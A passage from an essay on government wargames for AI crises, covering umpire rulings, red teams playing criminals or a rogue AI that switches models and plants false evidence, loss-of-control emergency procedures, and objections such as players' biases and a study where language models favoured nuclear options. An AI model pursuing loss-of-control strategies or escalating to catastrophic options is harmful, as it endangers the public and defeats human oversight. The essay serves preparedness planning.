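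| Share intelligence widely | Obtain it and plant evidence against a foreign state | Two points, and a risk of exposure | Two agencies blame different culprits |

Red's three points are enough to switch models and change targets, but not to use the false evidence as well. The cabinet's measures can also affect the result. Suppose the written odds of a successful switch are 70%, but the cabinet has persuaded hosting companies to delay downloads of the rival model. The three umpires write 50%, 55% and 65%, so the switch gets the middle estimate, 55%, and a dice roll determines whether it succeeds. If it fails, the cabinet has gained some time, which could not have happened in the original script.

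The prepared replies let the control cell brief the cabinet after a half-hour break. But if the red team could only choose among them, the exercise would still be a script, with three branches that the organisers had thought of. The red team must therefore be free to reject all three and propose something else, which means the umpires will sometimes have to rule in a hurry.

The second run is the most important part to keep if time runs short. Officials in the original exercises asked for remedies such as agreed thresholds for a national crisis. In the second run, they can add a threshold to their first-turn decisions and see whether the criminals keep each attack below it.

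Organisers can make the opponent an AI system by replacing the gang's goal with one drawn by lot and letting each turn stand for a day. The developer's staff should then play more of the defending roles, since they would probably see the first signs. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers write procedures for escalating an incident and test them in regular exercises.

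### Four objections

People can't imitate a system more capable than they are. Adler admits that a real superintelligence would probably have had better plans. Organisers can compensate a little by giving the red team extra time, a copy of the government's plans or a second attempt after a failure. Some of the agents' strength in July came from their numbers, which let them pursue several approaches at once. A red team can copy this by submitting five plans together.

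A defeat for the government will still be more informative than a success. If three people with these advantages defeat its response, an abler system very likely could too, but a response that holds against them is only weak evidence of how it would do against such a system. The objection hardly applies when the opponents are criminals or states, which is a good reason to begin with them.

Players also bring their own picture of AI. Someone who expects a ruthless machine will play one, and the officials may mistake that performance for evidence of how AI behaves. Language models have the same problem. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The best remedy is probably to have people who disagree about AI write the goals and abilities for different runs, and to publish those assumptions with the results. Organisers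 can also compare each version with real incidents, although there are few so far.

The findings may also help attackers. A report listing the hospitals a red team could shut down would be dangerous, so organisers should use fictional sites where they can and give details of real weaknesses only to people who can fix them. Too much secrecy also does harm, as when British care homes could not learn from Exercise Cygnus. METR's arrangement with OpenAI is a reasonable compromise. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR stated in it whether it thought anything important was missing.

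The most practical objection is that senior officials lack time. Smith and colleagues kept their sessions to two hours, and the reworked exercise takes three and a half. Shorter versions are possible. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame*, made by an animal-welfare group, adapts the AI Futures exercise to four rounds in three hours. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a game about AI development designed partly at Cambridge, now has five versions for different audiences.

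A cabinet may find it easier to split the exercise than to shorten it. Ministers could meet for an hour on each of two consecutive days, while the red team and the umpires work in between. This would take no more of the ministers' time than RAND's session, and the red team would have a night to study their decisions. The ministers' deputies could play the second run later in the week.
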